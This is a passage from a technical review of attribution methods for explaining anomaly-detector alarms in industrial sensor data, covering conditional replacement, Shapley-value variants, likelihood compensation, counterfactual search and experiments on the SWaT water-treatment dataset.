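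These methods can select different neighbours. Mishra and colleagues have released their code, so anyone adopting their method can check there which rule it applies.

The simplest rule would be to encode the whole window, including the fault, but the fault can then distort the replacement. In the earlier example of two level gauges, the autoencoder keeps only their average. If gauge A wrongly reads 2 and gauge B correctly reads 0, the nearest normal windows have both gauges at about 1, so the replacement for A is about 1 when it should be 0. With ten such gauges, one faulty reading of 2 would move the average only to 0.2. Encoding the whole window may therefore work well when many sensors carry the same information and the fault is moderate.

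Another option is to set sensor $j$ to its average before encoding, but this produces the same kind of input as marginal replacement. If the other sensors are far from average, the resulting window resembles the earlier case of a sensor stuck at 0, and an encoder trained only on complete normal windows may place it anywhere in the learned space.

A masked encoder, like the one Frye and colleagues use to generate missing readings, avoids both problems because its training includes incomplete windows. Training 51 separate encoders, each leaving out a different sensor, would also work. UMAP would need 51 separate fits.

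Neighbours could also be retrieved in two stages. Han describes how vector databases take at least twice as many candidates as they need from compressed records, then compare those at full precision. A plant could take a few hundred candidates from the embedding and rank them by the distance between contexts in the original readings. The ranking leaves out sensor $j$ exactly, but it can't recover good matches that the first stage missed.

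### Sensors that the embedding ignores

Mishra and colleagues use an embedding because distances in the original readings give every sensor equal weight, so irrelevant fluctuations can determine which windows are nearest. Suppose a flow meter depends only on its own valve, which is open half the time. The other 49 sensors vary independently, and each holds steady within a window. With standardised readings, a mismatch in the valve adds 200 to the squared distance between two windows. The other 49 sensors add 4,900 on average, with a standard deviation of about 990 across pairs of windows. The valve therefore has little influence on which neighbours the search finds.

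An embedding helps if it discards the irrelevant variation and keeps the state of the valve, but training doesn't ensure this. The autoencoder has eight coordinates for 51 sensors, and it reduces the reconstruction error most by describing variation that many sensors share. It may therefore leave out the valve and its meter, which are only two of the 51. The three neighbours could then have the valve in either state. If the valve is shut in the alarm, it should be shut in all three neighbours, but the chance of that would be one in eight. For that flow meter, the method would differ little from marginal replacement.

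A distance designed for each sensor would address this directly. For the flow meter, the distance could give more weight to the sensors that help predict its readings in normal operation, and little or none to the rest. The search would need a different distance for each of the 51 sensors.

Overlapping windows cause a related problem. If a window starts every second, consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 steps. When readings change slowly, the three nearest neighbours may all show the same event, shifted by a second or two. The average drop is then based on a single example. Requiring a minimum time gap between neighbours would prevent this.

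### Checking the replacements

Mishra and colleagues compare retrieval spaces by how strongly the final attributions point to the attacked sensors. This comparison is a useful test of the whole method, but it doesn't show whether the hybrids are realistic. Plant operators can check that with their own normal data.

The easiest check is to report, with each attribution, how far the alarm's context is from its neighbours' contexts in the original readings. Engineers can compute the same distance for normal windows from days left out of the reference log. If an alarm's neighbours are further away than those of nearly all these held-out windows, the attribution deserves little trust. Listing the sensor with the largest mismatch would also show an operator when, for example, a neighbour has the wrong valve open.

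Another check is to treat each held-out normal window as if it were an alarm, build hybrids from it and score them. If the replacements came from the conditional distribution, the hybrids would have the same distribution as real normal windows, and every sensor's average attribution over these windows would be zero. In the earlier example of three sensors with correlations of 0.9, conditional replacement gives an average of 0, while marginal replacement gives −11.6. A clearly negative average for one sensor shows that its hybrids tend to be less normal than the windows they came from.

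Engineers can also count how many hybrids would set off an alarm. With the threshold that Fung and colleagues used, about 0.05% of normal windows would. If 5% of one sensor's hybrids set off an alarm, that sensor's replacements often clash with their context.

These counts depend on the detector and miss any impossible combination that it scores as normal. To find those, one can train a classifier to tell hybrids from real windows and test it on days it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is well above chance, the hybrids are recognisably artificial. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because the classifier may be poor. The result also applies only to contexts like those in the held-out data, so each alarm still needs the distance check.

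## What happens when the other sensors are abnormal too

The main objection to conditioning in anomaly detection is that the other sensors may also be abnormal during an alarm. If their readings are unlike any that normal operation has produced, there are no matching normal data from which to draw a conditional replacement.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, computed exact conditional Shapley values for detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA). The probabilistic version of PCA gives a formula for the missing readings given the known ones, so the method needs neither neighbours nor sampling. But the model learns this formula from normal data, and Takeishi and Kawahara pointed out in 2020 that nothing guarantees it holds when the known readings are abnormal.

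When one sensor is abnormal, others often are too. In SWaT, 10 of the 36 attacks with a physical effect involve more than one point or more than one stage. Even an attack on one sensor can make others abnormal as the plant responds.

### Too few matching records

In the earlier example, three sensors have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Suppose the first reads 0 and the second reads 2, and we want to know what the third should read. In normal operation, the difference between two of these sensors has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a gap of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations. Among 600,000 independent normal records, we would expect only about five with a gap at least that large, and none with a gap of 3 or more.

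The estimators still return an answer when the other sensors are abnormal. The Gaussian formula puts the third sensor at 0.95, give or take 0.4, the same margin as in ordinary operation. A neighbour search returns the nearest records however far away they are. Checking that distance would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't give engineers a better attribution.

More data would not help much either. We know the distribution in this example, so 0.95 is the exact conditional mean. But if the true level is 2 and the first sensor is faulty, the third should read about 2.

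### Two falsified sensors and one correct one

Suppose an attacker sets two of the three sensors to 0 while the third correctly reads 2. The anomaly score is then 27.1, above the threshold of 9.3.

| Sensor | Reading | Expected reading | Conditional attribution | Marginal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each falsified sensor | 0 | 0.95 | 5.1 | −6.8 |
| Correct sensor | 2 | 0 | 26.1 | 20.4 |

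Both methods rank the one sensor that is reading correctly as the main cause of the alarm, by a wide margin. Replacing one falsified reading only lowers the average score to 22.1, because the other falsified reading still differs from the correct one. Replacing the correct reading lowers the average score to 1, because the new reading matches the two false ones.

A single faulty sensor that reads 2 when the true level is 0 would produce exactly the same window. Any method that uses only the window has to give the same ranking in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. For accidental faults, blaming the single sensor is usually sensible because two sensors rarely fail in the same way at once, but an attacker can make them do so.

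Replacing sensors in groups at least shows the operator both possible explanations, that the third sensor is wrong or that the first two are. If we replace the two falsified sensors together, given the correct one, the average score falls to 6, which would also end the alarm. With 51 sensors there are 1,275 pairs, which is manageable, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size.

Additional correct sensors can also settle the matter. Suppose there are more gauges with the same correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Two of them falsely read 0 and all the rest correctly read 2:

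| Number of gauges | Conditional: falsified | Conditional: correct | Marginal: falsified | Marginal: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 26.1 | −6.8 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 7.5 | −8.0 | −7.2 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 0.9 | −9.0 | −28.4 |

With five gauges, conditional replacement ranks the falsified pair first and marginal replacement ranks it last. With ten, both methods get the order right. So an abnormal context does limited harm when most of the sensors that carry the same information are correct. But a plant may have only two or three sensors for a given quantity, and then one false reading in the context can be enough to produce a wrong ranking.

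### Shapley values without any replacement

An abnormal context can distort attributions even when a method replaces nothing. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, define the value of a set of sensors as the negative log density of their readings in normal operation:

$$v(S) = -\log p(x_S)$$

The value function simply leaves out the sensors outside $S$, so it creates no impossible combinations. When sensor $j$ joins the set, the value changes by

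$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = -\log p(x_j \mid x_S)$$

which measures how surprising sensor $j$'s reading is, given the readings already known. If one of those is false, a correct reading can look very surprising.

Their test declares a sensor anomalous if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold. They compare it with a much simpler test that applies a threshold to $v(x_j)$, the negative log density of that sensor's reading alone.

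The two tests are provably identical when the sensors are independent. The joint density is then a product of the individual densities, so the value of a set is the sum of its members' separate values. Sensor $j$ adds $v(x_j)$ whichever sensors are already known, so its Shapley value, which averages these contributions, is also $v(x_j)$, and computing the full Shapley value is unnecessary. In 20 million simulated cases with independent sensors, both tests had the same error rates. When the attack added 10 to a sensor with a standard deviation of 2, each test was wrong in 0.87% of cases.

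The result for dependent sensors is more troubling. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only sensor 2, adding a constant to its reading. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged sensor 1 approached one. The simpler test wrongly flagged sensor 1 at a low, fixed rate, because it doesn't use sensor 2's reading.

A short calculation shows why. Let sensor 1 read its mean and let sensor 2 be $a$ standard deviations from its own. Leaving out constants, each value is half the squared Mahalanobis distance:

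$$v(1) = 0, \qquad v(2) = \frac{a^2}{2}, \qquad v(1,2) = \frac{a^2}{2(1-0.8^2)} = 1.39\,a^2$$

Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) + v(1,2) - v(2)\big] = 0.44\,a^2$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(2) + v(1,2) - v(1)\big] = 0.94\,a^2$$

Sensor 1 gets its share from the order in which sensor 2 comes first. If sensor 2 reads 5, sensor 1 should read about 4, so its correct reading of 0 looks very unlikely. This gives sensor 1 a Shapley value of 11.1, against an average of 0.5 in normal operation. The share grows with the square of the attack's size, so a large enough attack pushes it past any fixed threshold.

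The ranking is still correct because sensor 2's Shapley value is always about twice as large. A plant that uses the values only to decide which sensor to check first would check the right one. The failure matters if the plant automatically isolates every sensor above a threshold.

But the simpler test gives the same correct ranking. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(1) - v(2)$, so with two sensors both methods always rank them in the same order. If sensor 1 is stuck at its mean while sensor 2 correctly reads 2, both wrongly rank sensor 2 first.

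With three sensors, the two tests can disagree, and the simpler one isn't always better. For the earlier case of one sensor stuck at 0 while the other two correctly read 2, the values (again without constants) are:

| Case and sensor | Shapley value | Single-sensor value $v(x_j)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One stuck: stuck sensor | 6.9 | 0 |
| One stuck: each correct sensor | 3.7 | 2 |
| Two falsified: each falsified sensor | 2.4 | 0 |
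| Two falsified: correct sensor | 8.7 | 2 |

The Shapley value identifies the stuck sensor, while the simpler test gives that sensor the lowest possible value because 0 is its most typical reading. Blum and colleagues tested only attacks that add to a reading, by up to ten or more standard deviations. Such attacks suit a test that checks each sensor separately. Neither test identifies the falsified pair.

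### Filling in the readings that minimise the score

Takeishi and Kawahara avoid the conditional distribution by asking how normal the detector would find the window if the missing readings were as favourable as possible. Write $x$ for the window's readings and $y$ for a candidate replacement window. The value function is

$$v(S) = \min_{y}\, f(y) \quad \text{with } y_S = x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x$$

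The search keeps the known readings fixed and adjusts the others until the anomaly score reaches a local minimum. If the score stays high, the known readings must be abnormal, individually or in combination.

Deciding what counts as "close" for each dataset is difficult, so in practice the search minimises

$$f(y) + \frac{\gamma}{|\bar S|}\sum_{i \in \bar S} \mathrm{dist}(y_i, x_i)$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features, and $\gamma$ sets the price of moving away from the original readings. Takeishi and Kawahara use $\gamma = 0.01$ and report that the results don't depend much on it.

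The replacements depend on the window and on which readings are missing, whereas many earlier methods use the same reference values throughout. The search does not need stored normal data, but it requires a detector whose score has usable gradients, which rules out an isolation forest, for example.

Running a separate search for every subset would take too long. A faster method runs one search with nothing fixed and one for each feature with only that feature fixed, then averages these solutions to fill in the missing readings for larger subsets. For one detector with nine features, this cut the time per explanation from 278 seconds to 7 with no loss of accuracy.

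For the Gaussian detector, however, minimising the score is equivalent to conditioning, because the score is lowest when the missing readings are set to their conditional means. The minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the known readings alone. If we ignore the penalty for distance, this minimum is exactly twice the value function of Blum and colleagues without its constants. The Shapley values for the falsified pair are therefore 4.9 for each falsified sensor and 17.4 for the correct one, the same wrong result as conditional replacement.

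With other detectors the two approaches can differ, but the search also depends on the detector being reliable on inputs unlike normal data. The search minimises the score while holding the abnormal readings fixed, so it runs the detector on unfamiliar inputs and tends to select any that the detector wrongly scores as normal.

The autoencoder that compresses two level gauges to their average shows the danger. Suppose gauge A fails and reads 10 while gauge B correctly reads 0. The autoencoder rebuilds both as 5, so the score is 50. If we hold A at 10, the search can move B to 10, and if we hold B at 0, it can move A to 0. The autoencoder rebuilds the readings perfectly in both cases, so the score drops to 0. Each gauge therefore gets a Shapley value of 25, although the two gauges never both read 10 in normal operation. A stronger penalty for distance would discourage large moves like this,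 but it would also stop the search from correcting large faults.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, attribute an anomaly by how far each reading would have to move, not by how far the score falls. Their setting is a model $h$ that predicts one quantity $y$ from a set of inputs $x$, such as a building's energy use from the weather and the time of day. An anomaly is a large gap between the prediction and the measured $y$. The method looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that makes the measured value likely:

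$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \left\{ \frac{\big[y - h(x+\delta)\big]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \nu\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \right\}$$

The first term assumes that prediction errors are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. The second penalises large corrections, and the third favours corrections to only a few inputs. Each input's correction is its attribution. The method only requires querying the model, not access to its training data or internal workings.

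Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, argue that Shapley values are unsuitable here because they don't depend on the measured value $y$. When Shapley values are used to explain the difference $h(x) - y$, the measurement is a constant and cancels out of every attribution. In their demonstration, two anomalies had the same inputs, but one measurement was too high and the other too low. Shapley values were the same for both, while likelihood compensation distinguished them. But the argument depends on using the signed difference. If the score is the squared error, as in most of the detectors considered here, Shapley values do change with $y$.

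The method can identify the falsified pair if the operator knows which sensor to trust. If we take the correct sensor as $y$ and predict it from the other two as $0.474 \times (\text{sum})$, the prediction is 0 and the measurement is 2. With very weak penalties, the correction raises each falsified reading by 2.1, close to the true error of 2. But if we take one of the falsified sensors as $y$, the method lowers each of the other two readings by 1, which attributes as much of the anomaly to the correct sensor as to the other falsified one. Idé and Abe accept that attribution is ill-posed when $y$ itself is badly wrong. In a plant where any sensor may be faulty, choosing a trusted $y$ can be the hardest step.

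The corrections also depend on how sensitive the model is to each input. Suppose the prediction is $2x_1 + x_2$, and input 2 reads 5 too low. With weak penalties, the method raises input 1 by 2 and input 2 by only 1, because changing input 1 has twice the effect. A stronger preference for few corrections makes this worse, putting nearly all of the change on input 1, which was correct. The objective has no term for whether the corrected inputs fit together. Idé and colleagues say that users can add penalties for infeasible inputs, but the version they tested penalises only the size of the correction. Users also have to set $\nu$ by hand.

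Their work on an office building in India shows what the corrections mean. On one Thursday with unusual energy use, the method highlighted the time of day and the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays. That Thursday was a national holiday. The calendar inputs were accurate, and the energy use would have been normal for a weekend. The team concluded that the building was probably working properly and that the model lacked information about holidays. This was useful to the building's managers, but an operator would have been wrong to treat the highlighted inputs as faulty.

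*Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates a probability distribution for each correction instead of a single number. Like their earlier method, it applies only to models that predict one designated output.

### Searching for a nearby normal window

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would have led to a different result. Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, start from the window behind an alarm and change its last ten time steps until the detector accepts it. With $n$ steps, $d$ sensors and an altered window $\tilde W$, they minimise

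$$\big(f(\tilde W)-c\big)_+ + \frac{\lambda_1}{n\sqrt d}\lVert\tilde W-W\rVert_1 + \frac{\lambda_2}{nd}\lVert\tilde W-W\rVert_F + \frac{\lambda_T}{(n-1)d}\sum_{i,t}\big|\tilde W_{t+1,i}-\tilde W_{t,i}\big|$$

The first term is zero once the score is at or below a chosen level $c$. The next two keep the altered window close to the original, and the last keeps each sensor's trajectory smooth. The search collects up to 100 acceptable windows because there is often more than one reasonable way to repair a window. A sparse version gives each sensor a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much its readings may change. The weights show which sensors the search had to alter.

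The search doesn't condition on the other sensors, so it is no harder to run when they are abnormal. But for the falsified pair, the preference for small changes again leads to the sensor that is reading correctly. Lowering that sensor from 2 to 1.17 is enough to end the alarm. Raising the two falsified sensors instead would mean moving each to about 0.93, which is more than twice as much change in total.

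The altered windows may also be unrealistic. The objective encourages realism only by favoring smoothness over time. It has no term that preserves the relations between sensors, so the search can stop at an impossible combination of readings that the detector happens to accept, much like an adversarial example that a classifier mislabels.

Sulem and colleagues measured this trade-off on data from 28 servers with 38 measurements each. They compared the gradient search with a simpler method that forecasts the ten steps from the readings before them and keeps the forecasts that the detector accepts. With one detector, the gradient search stayed closer to the original window but produced less realistic windows, as measured by their distance from a typical forecast. Its windows were on average 32 units from the original and 342 from a typical forecast, while the accepted forecasts were 367 units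 from the original and 18 from a typical forecast.

The sparse search also missed most of the anomalous measurements. With that detector, 61% to 68% of the measurements the search changed were anomalous, but it changed only 7% to 28% of all the anomalous ones. With a second detector, 20% to 22% of the measurements it changed were anomalous, and it changed 10% to 33% of all the anomalous ones.

The forecasts are more promising when the other sensors are abnormal too, because they use readings from before the fault instead of the other sensors' readings during it. If all three sensors in the example had been steady at 2 until the attack, a forecast would predict about 2 for all three. The two that dropped to 0 would then stand out, even though they agree with each other.

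Forecasting from earlier readings depends on those readings being normal, which Sulem and colleagues assume. A slow drift or a delayed alarm breaks this assumption. The detector caught the SWaT attack on AIT-504 late, so a forecast from the readings just before the alarm would have started from falsified data.

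## Experiments on when conditioning helps

A clean test of conditioning would keep the detector, the faults and the attribution rule the same and change only the source of the replacements. In the closest experiment, on medical, chemical and network records, conditioning helped a lot with artificial faults but not with real anomalies. Conditioning also did better in experiments on plant data, but these changed several things at once, so it is harder to say how much of the gain came from conditioning.

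### Fixed references and nearest neighbours

Takeishi and Kawahara ran KernelSHAP on six public datasets with two sets of replacement values. One set held the centres of eight clusters of normal records and was the same for every input. The other held the eight normal records nearest to the input. They first published the test in 2020 and reran it for a 2023 version of the paper.

Their four detectors were small by current standards: a mixture of two to four normal distributions, a variational autoencoder with two different anomaly scores, and a hybrid of the two kinds of model. To create faults, they took normal records held out of training and shifted one feature by one to two standard deviations, or flipped it if it was a yes-or-no feature. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the disturbed feature when the score is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The "own error" column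 is for ranking the features by their individual errors, without replacing any.

| Data | Features | Training records | Own error | Cluster centres | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 6 | 2,869 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Breast tumours | 9 | 164 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Network attacks | 10 | 12,310 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Lymph nodes | 59 | 109 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
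| Musk molecules | 166 | 2,294 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Heart rhythms | 274 | 256 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Neighbours did better than cluster centres in 20 of the 24 combinations of six datasets and four detectors, and tied in the other four. The median reciprocal rank was 0.36 with cluster centres and 0.72 with neighbours. Neighbours also did better when Takeishi and Kawahara disturbed two or three features at once. With two features disturbed, the median probability that a disturbed feature got a higher attribution than an undisturbed one was 0.60 with cluster centres and 0.82 with neighbours. With three, it was 0.60 and 0.80.

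All four ties are on the lymph-node data, which have only yes-or-no features. Both versions of KernelSHAP scored 0.08 there, the score a random order of 59 features would give. In the 2020 version, with one detector on these data, cluster centres scored 0.78 and neighbours scored 0.09. Neither version gives any reason to use neighbours on data like this.

The type of fault probably explains much of the gain elsewhere. If a feature is normally distributed, a shift of one to two standard deviations leaves it within two standard deviations of its mean about two thirds of the time. Most of the disturbed values were therefore within the feature's usual range and anomalous only given the other features. Marginal replacement is most misleading for faults of this kind.

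The experiment tests nearness to the input, which is not quite the same as conditioning. The eight neighbours are matched on the whole input, including the disturbed feature. With 166 features, one disturbed value hardly affects which records are nearest, but with six features it can lead to the selection of records that share the fault. KernelSHAP also used the same eight records for every subset of known features, whereas a conditional method would draw from a much wider range of records when only one feature is known than when nearly all are. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues treat nearness and conditioning as separate choices, and their formula can weight either marginal or conditional replacements by distance.

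Cluster centres are also a weak baseline. Integrated gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line from the training mean to the input and adds up the changes in the score, reached a median of 0.69 with that one fixed reference, close to the 0.72 for neighbours. As the table shows, ranking features by their own error did better than neighbours on two datasets, equally well on one and worse on three.

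### Real anomalies without known causes

The same study found no advantage for neighbours on real anomalies. The feature responsible for each of these anomalies was unknown, so Takeishi and Kawahara trained a classifier on both normal and anomalous records, explained its output with KernelSHAP, and treated the feature with the largest attribution as the correct answer. They kept only the cases in which this attribution was at least twice the next largest, which left enough cases in three datasets.

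Neighbours did better in six of the 12 combinations and worse in the other six, and the median reciprocal rank was 0.39 for both. The 2020 version had a similar result, with neighbours better in seven of 16 combinations, worse in eight and tied in one.

This is weaker evidence against neighbours than it looks, because the answers treated as correct come from KernelSHAP and may have the same distortions as the method under test. The classifier may also separate the two groups by a feature that has little to do with why a particular record is unusual. Still, the large gains in the artificial test come from faults that the researchers designed, affecting one to three features at a time in otherwise normal records, and real anomalies may be different.

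### Whole trajectories without conditioning

Replacing values in a time series can break the relations between sensors and each sensor's own pattern over time. ShaTS, the method of Franco de la Peña and colleagues, preserves only the patterns over time, so it shows how much one can gain without conditioning.

When standard KernelSHAP replaces a random subset of individual readings, a sensor's trajectory can jump back and forth between the alarm window and the background window. ShaTS avoids this by replacing either a sensor's whole trajectory or none of it, but it still draws the background windows from the log without regard to the context.

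Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared ShaTS and KernelSHAP on SWaT with the same detector and background windows, summing KernelSHAP's values for each sensor afterwards. The detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks in their test data. ShaTS ranked an attacked sensor or actuator first in 14 of those 21 attacks and KernelSHAP in 6 (13 and 5 by a strict reading of their per-attack table). ShaTS identified the right stage of the plant in 19 attacks and KernelSHAP in 8. In one attack on the conductivity sensor AIT-504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the attribution and KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%.

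Grouping therefore more than doubled the number of correct answers without any conditioning. Lower sampling noise may explain part of this gain. KernelSHAP estimated 690 values from 3,428 subsets, about five subsets per value, while ShaTS estimated 44 values with up to 880 subsets for each.

The setting was also easier than most because the detector had learned from labelled attacks, and the training and test data could contain different parts of the same attack. The background windows, which supplied the "normal" replacements, included 12.1% that came from attacks.

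### Conditional replacement on SWaT

Mishra and colleagues' method replaces one sensor's trajectory with those from three similar normal windows. They compared it with KernelSHAP, ShaTS and four causal methods, the best of which was AERCA. AERCA learns how each sensor's past readings help to predict the others. The table shows recall on SWaT when the detector is a variational autoencoder. The last two rows differ in the embedding used to find the similar windows.

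| Method | Top-3 recall | Top-5 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.330 | 0.455 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Conditional, autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |

KernelSHAP did no better than a random order, so beating it is weak evidence for a method, and the comparison with ShaTS matters more. With the software's default setting, KernelSHAP would estimate 2,550 values, one for each reading in a 50-step window, from about 7,100 subsets.

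These recall figures are averages over 36 attacks. The difference of 0.144 between ShaTS and the autoencoder version is about five attacks, and the UMAP version's lead is about three. If we treat the attacks as a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.537 runs from about 0.38 to 0.69 and includes the ShaTS result. Comparing the methods attack by attack would be more precise, but Mishra and colleagues report results for individual attacks only for their own two versions.

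Neither the autoencoder version nor the UMAP version was clearly better. The autoencoder version had higher top-3 recall on four attacks, the UMAP version had higher recall on five, and they tied on the other 27. Each version ranked no affected sensor in the top three in 14 attacks, ten of which were the same for both. In six attacks, the autoencoder version ranked no affected sensor in the top ten.

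One of the ten shared failures is the attack on AIT-504 that ShaTS identified clearly in the earlier study. Here both conditional versions gave that sensor about 1% of the attribution. This detector learned only from normal data, whereas the one in the earlier study learned from labelled attacks. If a detector barely responds to a sensor, a better replacement can't give that sensor a high attribution.

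Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector catches. The other columns give top-3 recall.

| Detector | F1 | ShaTS | Conditional, UMAP | Conditional, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.926 | 0.393 | 0.481 | 0.537 |
| Autoencoder | 0.934 | 0.332 | 0.402 | 0.425 |
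| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.948 | 0.407 | 0.462 | 0.490 |
| Convolutional network (TCN) | 0.975 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.555 |
| Transformer | 0.959 | 0.475 | 0.518 | 0.564 |

Both conditional versions beat ShaTS with all five detectors, so the result is less likely to be due to chance, although the five tests use the same attacks. The autoencoder version's lead is largest with the detector used in the main comparison. With the other four, it is between 0.083 and 0.093, or about three attacks.

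The choice of detector matters as much as the choice of replacement. ShaTS with the transformer has higher recall than either conditional version with the plain autoencoder. The two detectors with the highest F1 scores also have the highest recall with ShaTS and with both conditional versions.

### Separating conditioning from the other changes

The three replacement methods differ in more than the source of their replacements:

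| | KernelSHAP | ShaTS | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it replaces | Sets of single readings | Sets of whole trajectories | One whole trajectory |
| Source of replacements | Any background window | Any background window | Three similar normal windows |
| How it assigns credit | Shapley value | Shapley value | Drop in the score |

Top-3 recall is 0.482 higher with the autoencoder version of the conditional method than with KernelSHAP. About 70% of that gain is the difference between KernelSHAP and ShaTS, neither of which uses the context. The remaining 30% is the difference between ShaTS and the conditional method, which changes both the replacements and the rule for assigning credit. Some of that 30% may come from dropping Shapley values, which can spread credit over healthy sensors.

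A further experiment would settle the matter by replacing one whole trajectory at a time, as the conditional method does, but taking the replacements from randomly chosen normal windows. Mishra and colleagues ran this version but give no recall figures for it, only a pair of heatmaps comparing it with the conditional method. With random windows, several healthy sensors get high attributions, while with similar windows the attribution is concentrated on the faulty one. This is a single example and could be unusual. Three random windows are also a very small sample of the plant's normal behavior, so some of the high attributions to healthy sensors may be noise that more windows would average out.

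Their test of the number of neighbours comes close to filling the gap. Top-3 recall for the autoencoder version rises from 0.472 with one neighbour to 0.537 with three, and stays at 0.550 from ten to fifty. The UMAP version rises more slowly, from 0.468 to 0.511. Even fifty neighbours are a small part of the log. The SWaT data have 49,500 time steps, so fifty windows of 50 steps cover at most about 5% of them, and less if the windows overlap. The steady recall up to fifty therefore doesn't show that closeness hardly matters. Increasing the number until the neighbours covered the whole log would have turned the method into marginal replacement, and the curve would then have shown how much the context helps.

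They also compared neighbours from the two embeddings with neighbours from the original readings, and both embeddings did better on their measure of confidence. This comparison is cleaner than the one with ShaTS because it changes only how the method finds similar windows. But all three versions condition on the context, so the result supports the learned space without showing how much conditioning itself contributes.

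Mishra and colleagues don't report a ranking by each sensor's own reconstruction error, which takes less computation, although two of their detectors are autoencoders. In the earlier study by Fung and colleagues, that ranking put the manipulated sensor in the top ten for about 70% of the attacks that the detectors caught. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the autoencoder version's top-10 recall is 0.694. The two figures come from different detectors and different sets of attacks, so we can't tell from them which method is better, but they are close enough to make a direct comparison worthwhile.

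### Confidence scores

Recall ignores how far the true sensor stands out from the rest. Mishra and colleagues therefore add a confidence-weighted score, which uses each sensor's share of the total attribution:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_\ell |\phi_\ell|}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C \cap \text{top } K} \text{share}_j$$

Here $C$ is the set of sensors that the fault affects. If $C$ contains one sensor, and that sensor ranks in the top $K$ with 60% of the total attribution, the score is 0.6. If it ranks lower, the score is 0.

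With $K = 3$ on SWaT, ShaTS scores 0.122, the UMAP version 0.243 and the autoencoder version 0.245. Six of the 36 attacks account for 58% of the autoencoder version's total, and in each of these six the affected sensors receive more than two thirds of the attribution.

The method identified attacked actuators with lower confidence than attacked sensors. In 17 attacks, the autoencoder version ranked every affected sensor or actuator in the top three. The average score was 0.55 for the 13 attacks on sensors and 0.16 for the 4 attacks on pumps or valves.

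The doubling over ShaTS is hard to interpret because the share depends on the attribution rule as well as on the replacements. Conditioning can raise or lower the share. In the earlier three-sensor example, conditional replacement raises the stuck sensor's share from 39% to 64% but lowers the spiking sensor's share from 95% to 69%.

The published scores also don't quite fit the formula. With two affected sensors, the shares add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5, but the per-attack tables give 0.688 and 0.803 for one attack on two sensors. Perhaps the software doesn't always divide by the number of affected sensors.

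### Timing scores

Another measure combines how soon the explanation finds an affected sensor with how consistently it does so. Let $t_0$ be the start of the anomaly, $T$ its length and $t^*$ the first time an affected sensor appears in the top $K$. The early score is

$$E = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t^* - t_0}{T}\right)$$

The persistence score $A$ is the share of the anomaly during which at least one affected sensor is in the top $K$. With equal weights, the combined score is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $A$, $2EA/(E+A)$. For example, with $K = 3$, if an attack lasts 600 steps and an affected sensor first appears in the top three after 60 steps and is there for half of the attack, then $E = 0.9$, $A = 0.5$ and the combined score is 0.64.

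On SWaT with $K = 3$, KernelSHAP scores 0.064, ShaTS 0.422, and the two conditional versions 0.503 and 0.504. With $K = 5$, the conditional versions' lead over ShaTS shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.05.

A method can easily get a high early score by luck. If it ranked 51 sensors in a new random order at every step, a given sensor would reach the top three after about 16 steps on average, which gives an early score of 0.97 for an attack of 600 steps. Persistence would be only 0.06, which lowers the combined score to about 0.11. When an attack affects several sensors, finding any one of them is enough for the maximum score on both earliness and persistence.

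### Window length and computing time

The conditional method works better with short windows. The table gives top-3 recall on SWaT:

| Steps in the window | Autoencoder | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.513 |
| 50 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| 100 | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| 200 | 0.287 | 0.393 |
| 500 | 0.287 | 0.425 |

At 200 steps, the autoencoder version has lower recall than ShaTS had at 50. Mishra and colleagues chose 50 steps for their main results as a compromise between context and accuracy. The autoencoder version had higher recall with shorter windows, so this choice did not maximize its headline figure, though it did maximize the timing score for both versions.

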